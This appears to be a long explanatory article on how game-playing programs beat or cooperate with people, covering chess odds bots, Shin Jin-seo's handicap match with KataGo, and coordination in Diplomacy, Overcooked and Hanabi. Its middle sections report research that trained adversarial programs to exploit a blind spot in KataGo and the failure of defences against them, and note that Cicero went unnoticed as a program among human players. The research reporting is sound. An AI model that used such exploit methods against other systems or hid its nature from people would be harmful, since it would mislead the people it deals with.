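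In a lost position, the bot's best choice may be a move with a clear refutation. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a forum user asked why a king move that allowed checkmate was better than a rook move. Kaufman replied that the mate required a sacrifice that even a grandmaster might miss, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning. The older programs that Jansen described would probably have given up the rook.

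Navara's approach was almost the opposite of the bot's. He told Sadler that he had tried to keep his king safe, exchange queens, keep positions simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. When he managed this, Leela got almost no chances. He was short of time in both of the games he lost, and in one of his two draws he allowed a stalemate while a knight ahead.

### The effect of thinking time

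Benjamin did far better against the knight-odds bot in games that lasted six or seven times as long. At 10+3 he had won 1 game, drawn 14 and lost 62. In the classical games he scored 4½ out of 8, an improvement of a little over 400 Elo points. Eight games are too few to measure the effect precisely, and he had also prepared for the match, but the direction is clear. Liang also did better with more time, as he lost six of his ten games at 3+2 but won one and drew three of the four slower ones.

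Even one extra second per move seemed to help human players in the queen-for-knight challenge. The bot's performance rating was more than 100 points higher at the fastest time limits than at 3+1, although some of that difference came from people gaining experience before they switched to the slower games.

Leela Chess Zero's estimate for rook odds is larger. Since February 2025, the bot had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Its rating in Jerusalem was 2321, almost 600 points lower. According to Leela Chess Zero, people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in classical games than at 3+2, so a handicap seems to widen the gap. But the two groups of opponents were very different. If we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 2909 − 2417 = 492 points, which is no wider than usual.

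The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from the Jerusalem results that a fair classical match would require a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Benjamin, officially rated 2473, narrowly won at knight odds. His win is consistent with the estimate because he played few games and had practised a lot, and because the bots improved considerably during 2025.

People with more time make fewer mistakes against the bots, which suggests that many of their blitz losses come from hurried calculation. Extra time should not fully remove a blind spot. Benjamin thought he would do no worse with 60 minutes than with the 90 originally planned. He said that many moves would be winning at knight odds, so his task was mostly to make sure he had overlooked nothing. The Jerusalem players had 90 minutes and still lost more than half their games at rook odds, so a shortage of time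 can't be the whole explanation. But some of them did get into time trouble, and nobody has checked whether different players missed the same kinds of move.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, argues in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that the fast games prove little because people make "dumb errors of blindness" at such speeds. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for a small prize, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games than in blitz. He also thought a strong grandmaster at 3+1 made about as many errors as a player rated 2200 at 30+10. If so, blitz against a grandmaster is a fair substitute for a slower game against a much weaker player, but not against another grandmaster.

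### What players say about the games

Many people who lose to the bots have the impression that the bots exploit human blind spots. Others say the games feel like playing while tired, because they keep blundering in positions that don't seem difficult. That description fits slips as well as it fits blind spots, and a player who has just lost is not well placed to tell which caused the blunders.

The most detailed account is *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* by ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master whose club teammates are mostly rated 2200 or higher. It describes the team losing with an extra queen to unexpected passed pawns and mating attacks that they spotted too late. With an extra rook, ArnieChipmunk found that both rooks were often passive, while Leela's only rook supported a devastating attack. ArnieChipmunk needed almost 100 attempts to win at rook odds and 150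 to win at knight odds with White. The win with Black finally came from reaching the same endgame repeatedly and playing it a little better each time. Leela repeated its plan there, even though Stockfish rated another defence higher.

After almost a thousand games against Leela at knight odds, ArnieChipmunk had scored barely 1%. But the player resigned most of those games early because the opening wasn't the one they wanted, so the 1% in the Lichess records greatly overstates the bot's strength. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how the same player won with Black when the bot was missing its other knight, using a rook sacrifice that Morphy had devised in the nineteenth century. Leela went straight into the sharp line, and the win took only a few serious tries.

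Online results generally have this problem, because people choose their own handicap and time limit, and a few play an enormous number of games. A queen-odds leaderboard that a forum user posted in reply to Kaufman in May 2025 included one player with 3,421 games. The bots had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, but we can learn less from those games about how a typical player would do than we might expect from the total. The 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem are probably more informative.

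### Aimed play or plain strength?

Strong engines could outplay grandmasters at a handicap before anyone trained a network for handicap play. Benjamin lost an earlier match to Komodo at various odds by 2½–1½. He said in *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin* that it had mostly stopped his plans "before I realized I even had them". That sounds like plain strength, and the Leela bots are at least as strong. Kaufman says that people lose to them partly because they are outplayed in general and partly because they blunder, and that the balance varies from game to game. Losing at queen odds usually takes a fairly obvious blunder, but a blunder in any game doesn't show that the bot chose its moves to provoke it.

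Two forum users disagreed about this after Nakamura's rook-odds match. One said that the bot plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which works well against people but probably not against engines. The other, Kaufman, answered that the odds bots were far better than any normal engine at giving odds to programs trained on human games. He expected their advantage to be smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. If he is right, the bots have learned some things about playing with fewer pieces that work against any opponent, and others that work mainly against people. He gave no figures for either.

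Some of the adaptation to human opponents happens outside the network. Kaufman writes the bots' opening book and regularly removes lines that have done badly in games, including games against people. He thinks this is why Benjamin's results got slightly worse in January 2025, although the network hadn't changed. He also tunes the search settings, so the bots' results reflect both what the program learned by itself and years of correction by a grandmaster who could see what worked against people.

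The best evidence that aiming helps is still the contrast between Navara's match and Liang's, along with Joshi's comparison of the two search methods at queen odds. The two matches are ambiguous, though, because training on odds games taught the network both how human-like opponents go wrong and how to evaluate positions with missing pieces. To separate these effects, someone would have to train a second network on odds games against an equally strong opponent and have both networks play the same grandmasters.

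## Can people learn to answer the machine, or turn its own weaknesses against it?

Jeffery Xiong's win over Leela's queen-for-knight bot suggests that a strong player can sometimes adapt to such a program. Go offers better evidence about long-term learning, because professionals have studied with programs stronger than themselves for most of the past decade. Researchers have also found a method that an amateur can use to beat one of those programs.

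### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If it estimated Black's chance at 52% after its own choice and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move was 3 percentage points worse. The comparison used 58 billion simulated positions, or about 10,000 per move.

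The quality of professional Go players' moves had changed little for decades, but it improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Novel moves, those not seen in earlier games, also became more common and became associated with better decisions. Researchers suggest that Go programs encouraged professionals to break with tradition and explore.

The data can't fully separate exploring from copying. If a professional is the first person to play a program's favourite move, the move counts as novel, and another program will probably rate it highly. No group of professionals went without the programs, so the evidence that the programs caused the improvement is mostly its timing. But copying would still be a form of learning. If players improved by giving up rules their teachers had passed down, some of their earlier errors came from blind spots that their training had created, as Fan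 Hui's comment on move 37 also suggests.

In a 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said Go programs showed that a player can break off any standard opening sequence when another part of the board matters more. Professionals now rely less on memorising exact sequences and more on understanding the principles behind them, although a few long sequences are still worth memorising.

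The best players don't treat a program's recommendations as final. Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, as writing that a truly brilliant move "must surpass even" the AI's calculations. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own championship games, has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move a mistake and preferred another.

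### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried a more direct method with chess, extracting ideas from AlphaZero's network and teaching them to four leading grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal PNAS in 2025.

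The researchers started from positions where AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play and rejected another. They recorded the activity of the network along both lines. If z⁺ is the activity in a position from the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity in the matching position from the rejected one, they looked for a list of weights v such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

for each pair of positions, with as many of the weights as possible equal to zero. Suppose the activity consists of only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) then give 5 and 1, so the second number may track something that AlphaZero's plan achieves. The method does not reveal what that is. A person has to look at positions with high scores and try to interpret them.

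The researchers used two filters to remove most of the candidates, which were of no use for teaching. First, they kept a candidate only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which suggested that people didn't already know it. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the candidate, and dropped the candidate if the training didn't make that version agree with the finished program more often on new examples.

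Four grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the same ideas, and finally attempted a new set. All four did better on the final set than on the first, though some improved much more than others.

Four grandmasters are too few to show how well the method works in general. There was also no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, so the experiment tested whether grandmasters could learn to predict those moves, not whether they would win more games. Still, the grandmasters apparently learned some ideas that human games seemed to lack, and did so from a small number of examples. This suggests that at least part of what looks alien in AlphaZero's chess is probably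 unfamiliar rather than beyond human understanding.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap in each, so he placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo received half a point in compensation for moving later, instead of the roughly 7.5 points that are fair in an even game. Morse values this handicap at about 18.5 points.

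Few people expected Shin to win. Morse estimates that FineArt, another strong program, beats professionals in about 90% of its online games at the same handicap. But those are casual games with a minute per move. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, according to the Yangcheng Evening News article *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

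| Game | Result for Shin | Points lost from his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Resigned | – |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 | 7 |

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, the Segye Ilbo reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). His trouble started on the third move, when KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse's account of a later interview, Shin concluded that the program was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones, and he played too defensively. He then felt he had to make up for this, so he started a fight in the centre, which he lost.

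It isn't clear whether KataGo was playing as it would against a weaker opponent. The strange move made Morse think the program was in handicap mode, which uses what it learned from unequal games. But he also said that some of these features had been turned down for the match, and that without them KataGo would almost never play such a move. If the mode was off, Shin lost points by defending against a plan that didn't exist. A machine's odd moves can therefore hurt a person who reads too much into them, even if nobody designed the machine to have that effect.

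The Yangcheng Evening News describes a similar problem in fights. When a program attacks, or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, people tend to assume it has already calculated the consequences, so they become cautious even where it has made a mistake. They would be more willing to test the position against a human.

For the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger, a long and complicated opening sequence that fills much of a corner and so left KataGo less of the board in which to catch up. A player new to the sequence would probably go wrong, but Shin had memorised it in earlier study, including KataGo's own answers. The program could not take into account that its opponent might have prepared. Later, KataGo attacked so strongly that Shin thought for a time he was losing, but he found the right reply and kept a small lead.

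Shin avoided large fights in the third game. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that both sides mostly took territory until he attacked with the game's 80th move and built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre. He turned it into territory and checked the score carefully until the end. Morse said that Shin deliberately gave up fractions of a point to simplify the position. This resembles Navara's approach to the knight-odds bot and titotal's exchanges against Stockfish.

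Shin said afterwards that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). But he had learned some of his second-game opening from KataGo. He seems to have combined what he learned from it about particular positions with a plan that suited a person protecting a lead.

### What three handicap games can show

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap. Shin started so far ahead that KataGo estimated his chance of winning the third game at 99%. The match shows that the best human player can sometimes keep such a lead against KataGo at 20 seconds a move, but not that he could win an even game.

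Shin lost only about 7 points of his handicap in the third game, but Morse doesn't believe he would have lost an even game by so little. That would make him almost KataGo's equal if he moved first and gave no compensation. A player who is 18 points ahead can give up some of those points to avoid complications, but in an even game Shin would have to do more of the kind of fighting that lost him the first game.

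Three games are also too few to estimate reliably how often Shin would win at the same handicap. If his chance in each game were 10%, the figure Morse gives for ordinary professionals against FineArt, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. His chance is probably higher than that at this time limit, but a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 9% to 99%.

Shin said that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap (Kim, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*). No earlier match was played under the same conditions, so the games can't confirm that the gap narrowed.

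The match may be more useful as evidence of what KataGo does better than people. Morse thinks Shin was the better calculator in all three games, but that KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see two sequences, one leaving him 7 points ahead and the other 9, and be unable to tell which is better. Professionals usually lose to programs through many errors of perhaps a fifth of a point each, rather than one large mistake. If Morse is right, KataGo ordinarily beats people by judging positions slightly better all over the board, and blind spots contribute little. In chess, by contrast, engines differ most from grandmasters in how much they calculate.

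The sponsors hope to hold the match every year. Morse expects that next time KataGo may use its handicap mode and think during its opponent's turns, still giving two stones. The handicap mode would make the match a better test of a program that aims at a weaker player. But if the organisers change both settings together, nobody will be able to tell which one affected the result.

### A strategy trained to beat KataGo

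Shin won without using KataGo's best-known weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022, revised 2023), described that weakness. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to defeat one opponent, and it often does badly against others.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. When searching ahead, the adversary chose its own moves much as AlphaZero does and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The Leela odds bots work on the same principle, but they learned from programs that only imitate people, while the adversary could use its actual opponent's network. Training the adversary took no more than about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

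The first successful adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early under computer scoring rules, which counted some stones that human players would have agreed to remove. Many Go players considered this a technicality. The researchers then protected KataGo against the trick and continued training, and the adversary found a more serious weakness.

In Go, connected stones form a group, and an opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. In the new attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones. KataGo's surrounding stones connect to form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from the outside. A competent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays close to 100% until just before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save it.

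The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time. Yet the adversary played so badly in general that ordinary amateurs could beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, as Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, reports from the Financial Times. (The headline has the result the wrong way round.)

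This is a blind spot by the definition used for people, because KataGo makes the same kind of mistake predictably and more search time doesn't reliably prevent it. The evidence is better than for most human blind spots, because the researchers could repeat the situation hundreds of times against an opponent that didn't learn from it. The result also shows how far a program can be from equilibrium play while beating everyone it normally meets. Morse believes that KataGo would lose by less than about 14 points to a perfect player who doesn't know where it goes wrong, but it can lose a whole ring of stones to one who does.

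### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, lightvector, has suggested an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, the network must pass information from stone to stone over several layers.

This works well for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because information that travels away from a stone doesn't come back to it by another route. In a ring, information can travel all the way round and return to where it started. If the network fails to recognise the returning signals as repeats, it may count a ring's four liberties as eight and treat the group as safe.

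Self-play would rarely correct the error. Two copies of KataGo misjudge the same positions, so neither would try to capture a ring that both evaluate as safe. They would also seldom build large rings. Search doesn't easily fix the problem either, because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine. By the time a search of ordinary size reaches the capture, KataGo may be unable to prevent it.

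Unlike KataGo, people can trace a ring with their eyes and notice that it has no safe space, even though they are far worse at judging the rest of the board. The weakness therefore depends on how the program works, not on a general lack of skill.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo or a similar program could learn to resist such attacks. They trained new adversaries against each of three defences.

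KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defence, adding hand-built ring positions to its training. For nine rounds, the researchers also alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other point.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
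|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The programs differed in strength and settings, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Some defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but none withstood an adversary trained afterwards. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general rule, which a person learns from one or two.

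The vision transformer's failure suggests that lightvector's explanation is incomplete. A vision transformer doesn't need to pass information from stone to stone, so it should be less likely to count liberties twice around a ring. Perhaps it learned a similar shortcut anyway. A more important cause may be that self-play gives any network too little practice with rings.

By 2026, the original attack seems to have lost most of its value. Morse told Lantz that it would no longer work against KataGo, because volunteers had trained the program on the positions it misjudged. They also collect other mistakes, especially in complicated positions where the program misjudges whether a group will survive. Morse thinks KataGo still has many blind spots, but that most are harder to understand than the ring, which became famous partly because it was so simple.

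Morse's opinion fits the results from 2024, because a known attack can stop working while a newly trained adversary still finds another. But he gave no test results, and a program that resists human players using the old method may not resist an adversary that has had millions of games to look for a new one.

### Chess puzzles that engines misread

Chess engines also misjudge positions that people can understand. In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose publicised a puzzle in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a few white pawns. An engine that scores the position by its pieces rates this as an easy win for Black. But pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king back and forth on light squares, where the bishops can't attack it.

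A person can see this without calculating many moves, because the plan never changes. An engine has to search a great many harmless bishop moves, and it may stop before it reaches the draw.

Tom Zahavy and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on positions of this kind and other difficult puzzles. It solved fewer than one in twenty of the Penrose positions after ordinary training, but nearly all of them after practising from those positions. Its network could therefore represent the right answers, but normal self-play had not trained it to look for them. AlphaZero could already treat a trapped piece as worth little, since it had beaten Stockfish by shutting in Stockfish's queen, but it had not encountered anything as extreme as Penrose's puzzle.

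Practising every unusual position in advance is impossible, so the researchers trained a group of AlphaZero players and rewarded them for playing differently from each other as well as for winning. For each position, the system chose the player that seemed most likely to do well. The group solved twice as many of the difficult puzzles as a single AlphaZero. It also played better in ordinary chess, where choosing a suitable player for each opening raised its rating by about 50 Elo points.

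All the players used the same rules and broadly the same method but still missed different things, which is useful evidence about where machine blind spots come from. Optimising differently from people may leave a program with blind spots that people lack, but part of the problem is that a program trained against itself becomes too much like its only opponent.

### Who finds the blind spots first?

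People and programs can each make mistakes that the other would easily avoid. A chess expert who sees a smothered mate may overlook a shorter mate that any engine finds at once, and KataGo may lose a ring of stones that an amateur would have saved. But a blind spot does little harm until an opponent finds it, and people and programs are not equally easy to study.

A fixed program is easier to exploit than a person. A researcher can copy it, play it millions of times and try again from the same position after every failure. It doesn't get tired or suspicious. Once someone finds an attack, it works against every copy until the developers release a new version. A person will notice a trick after falling for it a few times, and a researcher can't erase their memory of the previous game.

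Programs built to exploit people must therefore learn mostly from old games and from models that imitate human players. Even the best of these models are inexact, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary had access to KataGo's own network. This difference may partly explain why the ring attack wins almost every game against a far stronger player, while the odds bots exploit people less completely.

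However, professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo for years without turning this weakness into a way of winning. A second program found the ring attack, and Pelrine then learned to use it by studying that program's games.

Programs are in some ways easier to fix than people. Developers can add positions to KataGo's training and give every user the new network, while millions of Go players would each have to unlearn a habit. But people can often apply a lesson more widely. Someone who has seen one ring of stones captured will look out for the next, even if it has a different shape, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still lost to variations. In Go, the advantage has so far gone to whoever could experiment on the other side's latest version. Each repair has protected KataGo mainly against attacks its developers already knew.

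## When does a machine need to play as people do?

In chess, Go and two-player poker, a program can gain from human mistakes it never predicted. When a person and a program are on the same side, a mistake by either hurts both.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competing and cooperating with people through two small games in which the program moves first and the person second. In the competitive game, the program chooses the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it chooses the option that could earn the pair 8, but the person then makes the wrong move and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

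### Why the minimax guarantee disappears

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each can keep to the left or the right. The table shows the payoff, which is the same for both.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | 1 |

In games like this one, an equilibrium only means that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The players are in equilibrium if they both keep left or both keep right. The rules don't favour either side, so a program can't work out from the rules which side people use.

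In a two-player zero-sum game, the program wouldn't need to know how people play, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees it the value of the game against any opponent. In the driving game, both drivers keeping right is an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps right still scores −1 against someone who keeps left. The most a driver can guarantee against every possible partner is an average of 0, by picking a side at random.

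Self-play would settle on a side by chance. If one side happens to do slightly better early in training, both copies choose it more often until they always choose it. The program then scores perfectly with its own copy, but two separate training runs will end up on different sides half the time. If a task involved ten such arbitrary choices, two runs would agree on all of them only about once in a thousand times.

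Real tasks have conventions of this kind. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local custom about who goes first instead of a solution it found by itself.

With more than two players, strategies from different equilibria can be incompatible even if everyone is competing, as in the Lemonade Stand Game. Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker without using human data. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that it may have succeeded because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

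### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy offers many such opportunities. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's, and players can rarely make progress without such help. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is therefore one seventh, or about 14.3%.

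Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a zero-sum, two-player version of the game, France against Austria. Several of the best human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. It still scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

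The seven-player results were very different. In each row of the table, one program plays against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
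| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA are the best evidence for incompatible conventions. Each scored well below average when playing among copies of the other, and a difference in strength is unlikely to explain this because both used the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an attack in Diplomacy works only if one player's support exactly matches another's move. Two players who both want to attack a third can fail because each expected the other to lead.

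The agent that started from human games did very well against SearchBot, which suggests that the conventions self-play reaches depend largely on where it starts.

### A pull towards human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a search method called piKL that keeps a program close to human play while it looks for better moves. It starts from a human-imitation network, which gives each action a the probability τ(a) that a person would choose it. The program then chooses the action with a probability proportional to

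τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls the program towards the network's probabilities. The rule maximises the expected value minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the program's probabilities are from the network's. In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on everyone else's orders, so the program applies the rule to all seven players, recalculates the values and repeats.

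The table shows what the rule does with three invented orders.

| Order | Chosen by people | Estimated value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 0.20 | 69% | 59% | 1% | 0% |
| Less common | 29% | 0.25 | 30% | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Almost unheard of | 1% | 0.26 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 100% |

The program mostly imitates people when λ is large, and plays the order with the highest estimate, however strange, when λ is very small. At 0.01, it usually picks the best of the orders that people play fairly often. This is sensible if the estimates are unreliable. The strange order is estimated to be only 0.01 better than the less common one, and that estimate may depend on other players responding as only a copy of the program would.

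Jacob and colleagues tested several strengths of the pull towards human play, set by λ, in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search without the pull and predicted people's orders about 6% better. A mild pull towards human play made the program stronger, at least against opponents that imitated people.

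### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used piKL during self-play as well. They had found that an agent that starts from human games still drifts away from human play as training continues, unless piKL keeps it close. When their new agent, Diplodocus, predicts what others will do, it draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some of the players it models follow human habits closely and others mostly look for gains. For its own orders, it uses the lowest value after the first turn, which makes its play much less conventional than the play it predicts from others.

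The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people and four programs. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games. The 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games were ranked by Elo rating.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
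| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a human-imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so both versions of Diplodocus were fairly clearly better than DORA, but not clearly better than BRBot or the best human players. DORA scored about as much as an average participant, which is a poor result for a method that had beaten top players in the two-player game.

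Three expert players also judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three named one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

Cicero, from the same group at Meta, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn. Self-play from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, so Cicero learned from about 125,000 human games, of which 40,000 included conversations. An imitation network predicts each player's orders from the board and their messages with Cicero. piKL then adjusts the predictions according to what would benefit the player. If someone promises to withdraw a fleet, the imitation network gives the withdrawal a higher probability, but piKL lowers it if the player would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero chooses its own orders in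 response to these predictions, again with a smaller λ than it uses for others, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan.

In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. The organisers did not tell the players which games included a program, and nobody voiced a suspicion during play. The five-minute limit on each turn's negotiations may have helped Cicero escape notice. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it occasionally contradicted its own plans and that hurried people do the same. They did not test Cicero with a weaker pull towards human play, so the evidence that the pull itself helps comes mainly from the comparison between Diplodocus and DORA.

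### Cooking with a stranger

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Much of the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the data to build a model that imitated the players, then trained an agent to cook with that model. Two other agents trained without human data, one with copies of itself and the other with a population of similar agents.

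Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the self-play agent and p < 0.01 against the population-trained one). In some kitchens, a person and this agent did significantly better than two people.

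The self-play agents failed in ways that resemble the driving game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if both cooks would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave in. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one.

The human data helped less with real people than in simulations, where the test partner was a second imitation model. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapt. A person can learn that the agent always takes a certain route and step aside, which the imitation model could not do.

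They considered another explanation for the advantage. The imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have prepared its partner for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population hadn't helped. Later work makes it more plausible. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. Only CoMeDi, which had trained on a wide range of conventions, did better on average than an expert human partner, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The agent in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained with partners that played badly in different ways, and it collided with people less often. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve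 Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners and report better cooperation with new partners in new settings.

However, training an agent with varied partners helps only if some of them want what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained in a kitchen game with partners that all tried to score as much as possible, which meant making onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions, and the mixture earned no points.

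### Secret conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, using hints about colour or number. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned by themselves to use the hints "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

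In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) measured how well various programs play two-player Hanabi with different partners. Some partners are bots trained on human games, and another is a bot that follows conventions many human players learn from a written guide.

| Program | With itself | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the guide |
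|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards varied play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 with the guide | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra with the guide | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

In the second row, rewarding varied play almost completely stopped separate runs from choosing different conventions. But the runs all agreed on a way of playing that people don't use, and the resulting program was no better with human-like partners.

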